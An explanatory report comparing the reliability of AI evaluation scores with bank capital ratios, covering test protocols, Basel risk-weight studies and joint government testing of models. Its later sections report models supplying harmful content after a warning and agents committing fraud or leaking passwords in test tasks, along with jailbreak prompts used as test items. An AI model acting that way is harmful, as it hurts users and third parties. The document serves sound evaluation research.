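# Can AI evaluation scores be compared across developers and governments as bank capital ratios are?

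## Evaluation scores and the comparisons a regulator would make

An AI evaluation is a test of an artificial intelligence model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots and coding assistants. The tester gives the model a set of tasks, grades its output and combines the grades into a number, the evaluation score. The score is most often the share of tasks the model solved, so a score of 74% on a programming test means that it solved about three-quarters of the tasks.

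Companies publish evaluation scores when they release a model, largely to show how good it is. A model that can break into computer networks or guide a novice through making a dangerous chemical may need safeguards or restrictions, and scores seem a natural way for governments to identify such models. For this to work, a score from one company or country has to mean the same as a score from another. Bank supervisors already use the capital ratio in this way. It is a bank's capital divided by its risk-weighted assets (the sum of its assets, each multiplied by a weight for its riskiness).

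### One test from start to finish

In April 2026 the US government's AI testing centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers nine benchmarks, which are ready-made sets of tasks that testers can give to different models. One is a hacking test, CTF-Archive-Diamond.

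A tester begins with the items, which are the individual questions or tasks. This benchmark has 285, all difficult "capture the flag" challenges from a cybersecurity platform that Arizona State University developed. In each challenge, the solver attacks a deliberately vulnerable program to get a hidden string of text, the flag. The choice of items limits what the score can measure. These challenges test skill at breaking into software but hardly test other skills, such as talking an employee out of a password.

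The prompt comes next. It is the text that presents the item to the model and explains what to do, what tools are available and what form the answer should take. Part of it, the system prompt, stays the same from item to item. The US testers used DeepSeek's recommended system prompt and settings, including the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words.

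On a simple question-and-answer test, the model reads the item and writes one reply. To solve a hacking puzzle, it has to try something, look at the result and try again. Testers therefore put it inside a scaffold, software that gives it the tools, memory and repeated turns it needs to act as an agent. The US centre used a standard scaffold from Inspect, a software package for running evaluations. It also set a token budget, which caps how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may read and produce while attempting a task. The budget here was one million tokens, in a weighted count, and half that on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair. A model that runs out of tokens fails the item, even if it would have found the flag with another million.

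Captured flags are easy to grade because a program can check whether the string is correct. Other items have no single right answer, such as the open-ended, PhD-level research problems in FrontierScience, another of the nine benchmarks. A tester can pay experts to grade these answers or use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first one's output, usually with a written marking scheme. LLM judges make mistakes. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide that government testing bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026, advises testers to check a judge's grades against human grades on a representative sample.

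Last, the tester averages the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32% on the hacking benchmark, against 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison. The testers had results for only a subset of the items behind the 32% and used a statistical model to estimate the rest. NIST points out in separate work on statistics that an average of this kind may measure either how well a model does on these exact items or how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. A regulator worried about cyberattacks wants the second measure, because real attacks won't be limited to the benchmark's 285 puzzles.

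The items, prompts, settings, tools, budget and scoring together make up the protocol. Before the final run, a tester may also adjust the protocol to bring out ability that a first attempt would miss, for example by rewording a prompt that the model misread or raising a budget that was too small. This is called elicitation. The Network wants testers to do it on items separate from those used for the reported score, so that they don't tune the protocol to the questions meant to measure the model.

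### Capability evaluations and safety evaluations

The hacking test is a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do. A safety evaluation measures how a model behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes one example, a joint exercise in which institutes tested whether models that seem safe in English also follow safety rules in other languages. A tester might, for instance, give a model the same harmful requests in English and Swahili and count the refusals in each language.

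Mixing up the two kinds of test is risky because of refusals. A safety evaluation measures refusals, but in a capability evaluation they get in the way, because a model that declines to attack a network hasn't shown whether it could. When the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, they compared it with American models whose system-level safeguards they had switched off. The public versions of those American models have the safeguards on, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). So two competent testers could correctly report quite different hacking scores for the same model if one tested it with safeguards and the other without.

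A single set of questions can also yield both a capability result and a safety result. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of 600 "dual-use" chemistry questions, whose answers could serve a good purpose or a harmful one. Scale built the test in partnership with the US centre and ran about 30 leading models on it. This produced two results, neither of which could have been worked out from the other. The capability result, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), was that the models were generally right about half the time and the best of them about 67% of the time. The safety result was that models mostly answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use. Researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern.

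### Who produces the scores

Developers produce many of the evaluation scores, which appear in the technical reports and model cards released with new models. They know their own models best and have the fullest access to them, but they also choose which results to publish. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The US centre found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

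This large gap need not mean that anyone misreported a result. NIST reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one benchmark of hard science questions to check that its copy of the model worked properly. The two sides mostly used different tests. The US suite included benchmarks missing from DeepSeek's report, two of them closed to the public, and V4 Pro did worse on several of these. The centre committed to its suite beforehand, so it could not pick benchmarks by their results. Its choice of protocol also affects scores. The centre notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in system prompt, scaffold and token budget.

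The US centre, one of the government AI safety institutes that test advanced models, began as the US AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), receives. The same story says that Congress has been asking since August 2026 why the centre suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems perform. The centre still publishes on method. On 24 November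 it released a draft for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

The remaining testers are independent companies, non-profits and research groups that did not build the model and do not belong to a government. Scale was one such tester when it ran its chemistry test on other companies' models. These testers often have little money, and the Network wrote its July guide mainly for them. A business that deploys a model may also run its own tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the January 2026 notice of an earlier draft guide, was for all of these groups. It opens by stating that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

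Governments use the Network to try to make their practices more alike. It has ten members: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union as a body, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it took its present name, which adds "measurement" and drops "safety", and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. Not every member joins every project. The Australian government's account of the language exercise lists all the members except the United States as participants. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)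 says that agreeing on good practice "should enhance comparability between evaluations". Two scores are comparable when a difference between them reflects a difference between the models and not between the tests.

### Three comparisons

How much comparability a regulator needs depends on what the regulator is comparing. Take an invented case. A test consists of 200 hacking tasks, and the law demands extra safeguards for any model that solves half of them or more. Two governments' institutes, P and Q, both run the test on two developers' models, X and Y. Institute P allows a larger token budget, and for that reason alone its scores come out eight points higher. (Chance would move the scores as well, but the example leaves it out.)

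| | Institute P | Institute Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 44% (88 tasks) | 36% (72 tasks) |
| Model Y | 56% (112 tasks) | 48% (96 tasks) |

In a **threshold comparison**, the regulator checks one model's score against a fixed line, here 50%. The institutes' disagreement doesn't affect the outcome for model X, which both put below the line, but it does for model Y, because P's result triggers the safeguards and Q's does not. How closely the institutes need to agree therefore depends on how near a model's score is to the line, and rough testing is enough for a model far from it. If lawmakers chose 50% after looking at results from P, Q will pass some models they meant to catch, however careful and consistent its own work is.

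A **developer comparison** sets one developer's model against another's. If either institute tests both models, Y leads by 12 points. P's generous budget raises both scores equally, so it doesn't change the difference. A real budget may help one model more than the other, and then the error would affect the difference. The comparison requires both models to face the same test, even if that test is too hard or too easy for both. For this reason, the US centre controlled scaffolds and weighted token budgets in its DeepSeek evaluation.

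Comparisons become unreliable when each developer's score comes from a different tester, as is usual when someone reads two companies' model reports side by side. Y's lead shrinks to 4 points when X is tested P's way and Y is tested Q's way, and grows to 20 when the testers are swapped. If Q's scores had been 15 points lower than P's instead of 8, X would have scored 44% at P and Y only 41% at Q, putting the weaker model ahead.

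A **government comparison** sets one government's result against another's for the same model, so any gap comes from the testing. This is the most demanding of the comparisons. A testing error can be harmless when a score is far from a threshold, and it can cancel out when one institute compares two models, but neither applies here. P and Q agree exactly on how far Y is ahead of X, yet they disagree on the score of each model. This matters when one country wants to accept another's test instead of repeating it. Q's government cannot simply adopt P's figure for Y, because by Q's measurement Y needs no extra safeguards. Governments can avoid the problem by testing together and publishing one shared assessment, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. That works for as long as the governments are willing to share models, staff and conclusions.

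Bank supervisors check a bank's capital ratio against a legal minimum, investors compare the ratios of different banks, and supervisors in one country rely on ratios calculated under another country's oversight. Which of these comparisons, if any, could AI evaluation scores support?

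## How comparable bank capital ratios are

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that it does not have to repay, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. Losses on bad loans reduce capital first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before it becomes unable to repay its depositors. The capital ratio is the bank's capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, which count riskier assets more heavily. A loan of 100 adds 40 to risk-weighted assets if its risk weight is 40%, and 100 if its risk weight is 100%.

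A hypothetical bank has capital of 60 and has lent 1,000 to home buyers and 500 to companies. Its capital ratio depends on the risk weights applied to those loans.

| Source of the weights | Weight on home loans | Weight on company loans | Risk-weighted assets | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's own model | 20% | 80% | 600 | 10% |
| A more optimistic model | 15% | 70% | 500 | 12% |
| A more cautious model | 30% | 90% | 750 | 8% |
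| The regulator's standard weights | 40% | 100% | 900 | 6.7% |

The loans and capital are the same in every row, yet this bank could be comfortably above the international minimum, exactly on it or below it. That minimum is 8%, before the buffers that supervisors add.

The minimum comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where supervisors from the main financial centres agree on common standards. The Committee allows two broad methods of weighting loans by risk. Under the standardised approach, the rulebook sets the weight for each type of loan. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank that has its supervisor's permission estimates the risk itself. It mainly estimates the probability of default (the chance that a borrower stops paying within a year) and the loss given default (the share of the loan the bank then loses). A Basel formula turns these estimates into a risk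 weight.

In *Do Not Blame Basel*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, Arnal and Lannoo (2026) explain why supervisors accepted banks' own estimates of risk. A bank may know its borrowers well enough to estimate their risk more accurately than a standard rule would, and it has to study its risks carefully to build a good model. Standard risk weights can also mislead, because they treat two banks' loans alike even if one bank chose its borrowers much more carefully. The drawback of using banks' own estimates is that a low risk weight can result from safe loans or an optimistic model, and an outsider who sees only the capital ratio can't tell which.

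### What the Basel Committee found in 2013

Outside analysts had noticed that average risk weights varied widely between banks, and the Basel Committee set out to explain why. Its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) used supervisors' data on more than 100 major banks. Among the 67 banks that the Committee could also assess under its older rules, the average risk weight on lending ranged from 11% to 62%. The older rules fixed the weights for broad classes of asset, but the averages under them still ranged from 22% to 64% because banks hold different assets.

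To measure how much the mix of assets mattered, the Committee recalculated each bank's average risk weight using the industry's average weight for each asset class. Any remaining differences had to come from the mix, which accounted for about half of the variation. The other half arose within classes, for example when one bank gave its company loans higher weights than another did. The Committee tentatively estimated that real differences in risk and differences in practice contributed about equally to this half. Real differences in risk, including the mix of assets, therefore explained up to three-quarters of the total variation.

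The remaining quarter or more came from the choices of banks and their supervisors. This split is uncertain because nobody knows the true risk of a bank's loans, and even two banks that report identical risk-weighted assets can both be wrong.

The Committee avoided part of this difficulty by having banks assess the same borrowers, much as AI safety institutes have run joint tests on the same model. It sent one list to 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions. The final list had 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 large companies. Each bank gave estimates only for borrowers to which it was exposed, so it reported figures that it used in its real capital calculations. Because the borrowers were the same, most of the disagreement between banks had to come from differences in their practices.

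The Committee then estimated how much this disagreement could change a capital ratio. It assumed that every bank reported a ratio of 10%, then replaced each bank's weights for governments, banks and companies with the group's median weights and kept everything else the same. For 22 of the 32 banks, the ratio stayed within 1 percentage point of 10%. Of the other ten, eight rose, because their own estimates were more cautious than the median. The largest changes were a fall to 7.8% and a rise to 11.8%, which the Committee summarised as a possible effect of 1.5 to 2 points in either direction.

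These figures are illustrative, and the true effect could be larger. The three classes made up only about 40% of the banks' risk-weighted assets from lending, and the calculation treated each bank as average in everything else. When the Committee instead assumed that a bank was as cautious or optimistic in the rest of its lending as in these classes, the movements grew substantially. It advised caution about that version too, because a bank's position relative to the others changed even between the three classes. The shared list also covered less than 10% of the average bank's exposure to companies.

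Banks usually agreed on which of two borrowers was riskier, but they gave the same borrower different probabilities of default. Similarly, institutes P and Q in the earlier example agreed that model Y was ahead of model X but disagreed on both models' scores.

Banks disagreed most about how much they would lose after a default. For many of the governments on the list, the middle half of the banks' loss estimates spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Such gaps directly affect the capital ratio, because the Basel formula gives a loan twice the weight if the bank expects a default to wipe out 60% of it rather than 30%. When the Committee gave every bank the median loss estimate, the spread of risk weights on governments shrank by about 70%. Removing the disagreement over probabilities of default shrank it by almost half.

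Lack of data explains much of this. Large governments, banks and companies rarely default, so a bank has few past losses to base its estimates on. Supervisors visited 12 of the participating banks and found that some of the outliers had used expert judgement where data were missing. Several had applied estimates based on medium-sized firms to very large, creditworthy ones. The Committee cautioned that an outlier is not necessarily wrong. A bank that had raised its estimates because it lacked data could well be closer to the truth than the median.

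### Trading positions and household loans

Earlier in 2013, the Basel Committee ran a similar exercise on trading, where the risk is that market prices move against the bank. Its *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) describes how 15 international banks calculated risk-weighted assets for the same made-up portfolio, mostly simple bets on prices rising or falling. The highest and lowest results were far apart.

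A sizeable part of the variation came from supervisors. Some had restricted the modelling options of every bank in their country. Supervisors can also apply a multiplier to a single bank's modelled result, for instance because they distrust the model, and these multipliers alone accounted for around a quarter of the variation. Supervisors typically do not disclose the measures they impose on individual banks. An investor comparing a French bank with a Japanese one may therefore be looking partly at a difference in how strict their supervisors are, with no way to correct for it. Of the variation that came from the models, most was explained by a few of the banks' modelling choices. The exercise used an artificially simple portfolio, so it showed how far results could diverge, not how far they did on real trading books.

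A shared portfolio can show that banks' estimates differ, but finding out which bank is right requires comparing the estimates with what later happened. This is possible for household loans because there are so many of them and some default every year. The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) made this comparison using data from 35 banks on lending to households and small firms. Averaged across the banks, the estimated probabilities of default were reasonably close to actual default rates. The match was weaker for losses after default, and individual banks' estimates were often much further from outcomes than the average suggested. Local conditions explain part of this, since household lending is mostly local.

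The Committee also examined how 37 banks estimated how much a borrower would owe at default. This matters for credit cards and overdrafts, because people in trouble tend to borrow more before they stop paying. The banks' practices varied widely. Some estimates had no empirical support, and some banks justified an estimate for one kind of asset with data about an unrelated kind. According to Arnal and Lannoo, the same study found that average risk weights on home loans ranged from 5% to 80%. Real differences between housing markets and borrowers explain some of that range, but it was wide enough that supervisors doubted they could compare the resulting ratios.

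### Limits on models, the leverage ratio and the output floor

In 2017 the Committee completed Basel III, the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The reforms restricted banks' use of their own models where the evidence was weakest. When banks lend to other financial institutions or to companies with annual revenue above €500 million, they may still estimate the probability of default, but they may no longer use their own estimates of how much they would lose in a default. They may not use internal ratings at all for shareholdings. Regulators also set minimums for individual estimates. Under the new British rules, for example, a bank must assume a loss of at least 30% on the unsecured part of certain household loans.

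The leverage ratio avoids the problem of risk weights by leaving them out. It divides a bank's highest-quality capital by its total exposures, and the international minimum is 3%. If all of the invented bank's capital of 60 qualifies, its leverage ratio is 60 divided by 1,500, or 4%, whichever model it uses. But the bank could replace its safest home loans with speculative property loans of the same size and still report 4%. Regulators therefore use the leverage ratio alongside the capital ratio, as a check on it.

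The output floor lets a bank use its approved models, but its risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. For the invented bank, the standardised figure is 900, so the floor is 652.5. If its model gives 500, it must use 652.5 instead, and its ratio drops from 12% to 9.2%. A model that gives 600 also leads to 9.2%. A model that gives 750 is above the floor, so the ratio stays at 8%. The gap between the highest and lowest ratios shrinks from 4 percentage points to 1.2.

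The floor removes some real information along with the optimism. If the figure of 500 was correct because the bank had unusually careful borrowers, the bank must still report the same 9.2% as one whose loans justify 600. The floor also applies only to the total, so a bank can still make very low estimates for home loans if its figures elsewhere are high enough. European banks want regulators to soften the rule, partly because they consider it not sensitive enough to risk. Arnal and Lannoo disagree, arguing that the added capital requirement is small for the sector as a whole and that much of the complaint comes from banks losing an advantage they had gained from their models.

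### How far the floor applies in late 2026

The Basel Committee's October 2025 assessment, summarised in Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026), found that almost all members had written the Basel III standards into their own rules. But many of those rules will not take full effect for years, and the largest economies are on different timetables.

The European Union began applying the floor in 2025 at 50% and raised it to 55% in 2026. At 55%, the invented bank's floor is 495, just under the optimistic model's 500, so it can still report 12%. The floor starts to affect the bank in 2027, when the rate rises to 60% and its ratio drops to 11.1%. The full 72.5% applies from 2030. Even then, temporary concessions will lower the standardised figure for some loans, including certain loans to companies without a credit rating. Most of these concessions expire by the end of 2032,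 but the EU could extend some to 2036.

The floor itself may also change. Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission communication on competitiveness in single banking market* (2026) reports that the Commission will review it, along with the treatment of unrated companies and home loans. Formal proposals are due in the first quarter of 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Commission Communication on the competitiveness of the banking sector* (2026).

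The United Kingdom has final rules, but its floor is not yet in force. *PS1/26* (2026), a policy statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the British bank regulator, introduces the floor on 1 January 2027. One reason it gives is the "worrying degree of variability" in risk weights that the Basel Committee had noted. New rules for banks' own models of trading risk follow a year later. The UK plans to reach the full floor by 2030, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025).

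The largest US banks, by contrast, must currently calculate their ratios with both standard weights and their own models and meet whichever requirement is stricter, as the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration* explains. If American standard weights also gave 900 for the invented bank, it would have to use the 6.7% ratio, while a European bank with the same loans and capital and the optimistic model could report 12%.

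In March 2026, US regulators proposed to replace the two calculations with one. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would stop banks from using their own models for lending and operational risk (losses from fraud, system failures and the like) but still allow them for trading. The plan has no general 72.5% floor, which is hardly necessary for lending because banks could no longer use models to lower the weights on their loans. For trading, Arnal and Lannoo warn that a bank could in some cases choose the standard figure when it is lower than the model's, so the standard calculation would cap the requirement instead of setting a minimum. *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected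 a final vote within the month.

### Why supervisors can still use the ratio

Banks and supervisors at least agree on what to calculate. The Basel standards define which kinds of funding count as capital, which assets need a weight and how to combine them. When two banks' ratios differ, a supervisor can trace the gap to part of the calculation, such as the loss each bank expects if a government defaults on a loan. In the 2013 study, the Committee could replace one bank's estimates with the median and recompute the ratio because every bank used the same formula.

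Banks also calculate the inputs from audited accounts. Auditors check the value of the loans and the amount of capital, so a dispute about a bank's ratio is usually about the weights, not whether the 60 of capital exists. But American and European accounting standards differ on how far a bank may offset derivatives against one another. Arnal and Lannoo point out that comparing the reported ratios at face value therefore gives a false measure of the gap between American and European banks.

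Supervisors can examine a bank's model on site and make the bank change the result. The largest such effort was the European Central Bank's Targeted Review of Internal Models, which ran from 2016 to 2021 and produced more than 5,000 findings. It raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% on the models reviewed, and lowered the banks' ratios of highest-quality capital to risk-weighted assets by about 0.7 percentage points. A 12% increase would raise the invented bank's risk-weighted assets from 500 to 560 and lower its ratio from 12% to 10.7%. Substantial variation between banks remained after the review, which is why Arnal and Lannoo think supervisors also need the floor.

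Agreement on how to measure capital also does not make a bank safe. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the EU's stress test in July 2011 and needed a rescue a few months later.

Repeated exercises in which banks model the same portfolios give supervisors some idea of how large a gap between capital ratios must be to be meaningful. After the 2013 results, a supervisor had grounds to treat ratios of 10.5% and 10% as practically the same when two banks used their own models, and to take a gap of 4 percentage points more seriously. Supervisors could also see from the results which banks to question. Stefan Ingves, then chairman of the Basel Committee, said in its *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) that supervisors and banks were already using the results to improve consistency. Some banks had changed their models by the time the visiting teams arrived,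 partly because their own supervisors had followed up. The UK's new package, however, deletes the Benchmarking Part of the Prudential Regulation Authority's rulebook.

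## Repeatability and reproducibility, and what joint government tests found

The Basel Committee measured how far banks disagree by having them assess the same borrowers. Since 2024, AI safety institutes have run similar exercises in which several institutes test the same model. The results involve several easily confused kinds of agreement, most of which have names in measurement science.

### What agreement between results can mean

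The standard definitions of repeatability and reproducibility come from ISO 5725, an international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, and from the International Vocabulary of Metrology, a dictionary of measurement terms that several international scientific bodies maintain.

**Repeatability** is agreement between results when the same tester repeats the same protocol on the same model. If institute P from the earlier example ran its 200 hacking tasks again and model Y scored 55% instead of 56%, the test would be quite repeatable. Small differences are normal because a language model may answer the same question differently each time.

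**Reproducibility** is agreement between results when different testers measure the same model. P's 56% and Q's 48% for model Y show poor reproducibility. ISO 5725 assumes all laboratories follow one method, while the Vocabulary allows different procedures. The Vocabulary's wider definition suits AI evaluation better, because testers who share a benchmark often choose different prompts, tools and budgets, and those choices affect the scores a regulator receives.

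ISO 5725 also connects the two notions with a formula. It uses the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

reproducibility variance = repeatability variance + between-laboratory variance

In a hypothetical example, each institute's score has a standard deviation of 3 points from run to run, and the institutes' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 4 points. A single run at a randomly chosen institute then has a standard deviation of 5 points, because the variances add (9 + 16 = 25). If the institute averages nine runs, the run-to-run figure falls from 3 points to 1, but the total falls only to about 4.1, because averaging reduces chance error and not the effect of how each institute tests.

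Many computer scientists use "reproducible" differently, to mean that someone else can run the original code on the original data and get the same number. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, calls a result reproducible if a new team can obtain it with the original team's set-up, and replicable if the new team can obtain it with a set-up it built itself. Until 2020 the society used the two words the other way round. A developer that calls its evaluation reproducible may therefore mean only that it has published the code.

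Scores have **comparability** if a difference between them reflects the models and not the tests. This does not require reproducibility, because P and Q can each compare X with Y fairly even if their results differ. Reproducibility does not guarantee comparability either. If both institutes used a prompt that X tends to misread, their results could match exactly, and part of the gap between X and Y would still come from the prompt. The Vocabulary uses the word more narrowly, calling two results comparable if they trace back to the same reference, as lengths do to the metre. AI testers have no agreed equivalent of the metre.

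**Validity** is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. The July 2026 guidance of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science separates construct validity (the test measures the intended concept) from external validity (the results carry over to real-world conditions). Agreement between testers is no evidence that a test is valid. A multiple-choice quiz about computer security could give the same score in London and Singapore every time without measuring whether a model can break into a network.

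Testers can also agree on rankings without agreeing on levels, as P and Q do.

### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes prepared for the Network's founding meeting in San Francisco by testing Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta that anyone can download. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the exercise as a proof of concept. The institutes chose public benchmarks that they knew were probably too easy for the model, because they wanted to learn how to test together rather than learn about Llama.

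One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Yet the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's.

The teams then shared their code, read through the model's answers together, and traced the differences to two technical details. One was output parsing, the step in which a program finds the final answer in the model's text. A parser that expects "1200" may, for instance, mark "1,200 dollars" as wrong. The other was the token limit, which can cut the model off before it reaches its answer. After the teams aligned these details, Singapore's result rose to 96.2%. The share of answers it marked wrong fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about 60% of the model's apparent mistakes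 had come from the test setup.

The other benchmark that all three ran was SQuAD 2.0, in which a model answers questions about a passage and has to recognise when the passage does not contain the answer. Its usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that are correct and the share of the correct words that the model gave. If the correct answer is "Marie Curie" and the model writes "Marie Curie in Paris", those shares are 0.5 and 1, so F1 is about 0.67. A model can therefore lose points for being wordy, and instructions on how to answer can raise its score.

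Here the teams deliberately used different prompts. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions and did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, though Singapore included four worked examples. The American team asked for reasoning, wrote more prescriptive instructions and spent extra time improving its prompts for this benchmark. It scored 82.7, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the UK.

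| Test | Singapore | UK | US | Standard deviation between testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, before shared debugging | 89.9 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 3.4 |
| GSM8K, after shared debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 0.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | 4.7 |

The last column is calculated from the three scores in each row. For SQuAD 2.0, the mean is 77.8, and the institutes' scores differ from it by 0.3, 4.5 and 4.9 points. Squaring these differences, adding the squares, dividing by two (one less than the number of institutes) and taking the square root gives 4.7.

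That is 12 to 16 times the errors that the British and American institutes stated. Singapore AISI does not define the ± figures, but they are about the size of the standard error that the number of questions in each benchmark would produce. Such an error describes how far chance could move one institute's score under the same protocol. It therefore relates to repeatability and excludes any differences between testers. Someone who saw only the American result, 82.7 ± 0.3, would have had no reason to expect another competent institute to get 73.3.

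The SQuAD 2.0 scores differed because of prompting, not because of a mistake as on GSM8K. The American score is the better estimate of what Llama can do with careful prompting, and the British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get. The institutes discussed reporting a range of scores across prompting strategies, which would at least show how much the results depend on the prompt.

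The standard deviation of 4.7 points is only a rough estimate. If the three institutes were a random sample from a large group of testers whose scores followed a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the group's standard deviation would run from about 2.5 to 30 points. In fact they were not a random sample, and they had deliberately tried different approaches, which may have widened the spread. The 0.9 points for GSM8K may understate how much independent testers would differ, because the teams reached this agreement by comparing notes. Without the other two results, Singapore might have had no reason to doubt its 89.9%.

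### Ten languages and different human graders

The Network applied one lesson from the pilot in its next exercise, for a meeting in Paris in February 2025. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), members agreed on all the prompting for the cybersecurity part beforehand and used one software package, which saved time on reconciling results. The UK then ran the hacking tests itself, including 40 tasks in English and Korean with ten attempts at each. This made the results easier to interpret, but a test that only one institute runs provides no evidence about reproducibility.

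The larger part of the exercise covered safety rules in different languages, and the Australian government used it as its example of joint testing. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages and gave them to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. An LLM judge and human graders decided whether each response was acceptable.

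Human graders judged one model's responses acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Results in other languages were mostly somewhat lower than in English. However, comparing languages partly means comparing graders, because each institute graded the languages its own staff spoke. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote. But most languages had few graders, and some graders changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Human grading can thus fail on repeatability as well as reproducibility.

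The LLM judge disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, including Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). Most often, the model had given a warning and then provided the harmful content anyway, and the judge had accepted the response because of the warning. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named person's hair asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model explained what the test needs and recommended consulting a professional. The judge found this acceptable, but the human grader objected that the detail in the answer seemed to encourage the user.

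The Canadian institute, which graded the Cantonese responses, found a problem of validity with one prompt, which was supposed to test whether a model would help violate the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The institute graded by Canadian law, under which that copyright expired at the start of 2016, so a model that helped would have done nothing wrong. Graders in two countries could both apply the same marking scheme correctly and still disagree about such an item.

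To check repeatability, Singapore ran the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice, and judged the results consistent enough to use a single run for the main analysis. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but on slightly different computing set-ups. The published acceptability rates come from the single runs.

### Nine participants test agents

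The Network's third exercise tested agents and was the largest its members had run by then. In July 2025 they published a summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, and a full report, which came out again as a preprint in January 2026. All the members except the United States took part. A group led by Singapore tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, and another led by the UK tested hacking.

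The full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes the fraud and leakage tests, in which two agents faced 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were openly malicious, and others were innocent but contained a trap. For example, an agent might have to post tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password. One agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average, and the other in about 23%.

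Those rates come from human grades. The institutes also had two LLM judges grade every task. One disagreed with the humans in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, averaged across the languages. In some of these cases, an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The human graders failed it for starting, while the LLM judges sometimes passed it because it had not finished. The judges' grades also sometimes contradicted their own notes, for example when a judge noted that an agent had begun a harmful task but recorded the result as an outright refusal.

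When a judge disagrees with human graders on 23% of tasks, the score can be wrong by much less than 23 points, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that humans pass 46 of 100 tasks and a judge disagrees on 23. If the disagreements split almost evenly, the judge passes 45 or 47. If the judge wrongly passes all 23, the score rises to 69%. In the exercise, the judges were more lenient than the humans in most languages but stricter in Mandarin. Switching from human graders to a judge could therefore raise the score in one language and lower it in another, which would distort a comparison between the two.

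Human graders disagreed on whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and on whether unblocking a website is always unsafe, so their grades were not a firm standard either. With 156 tasks per language, grading three of them differently changes the score by about 2 percentage points.

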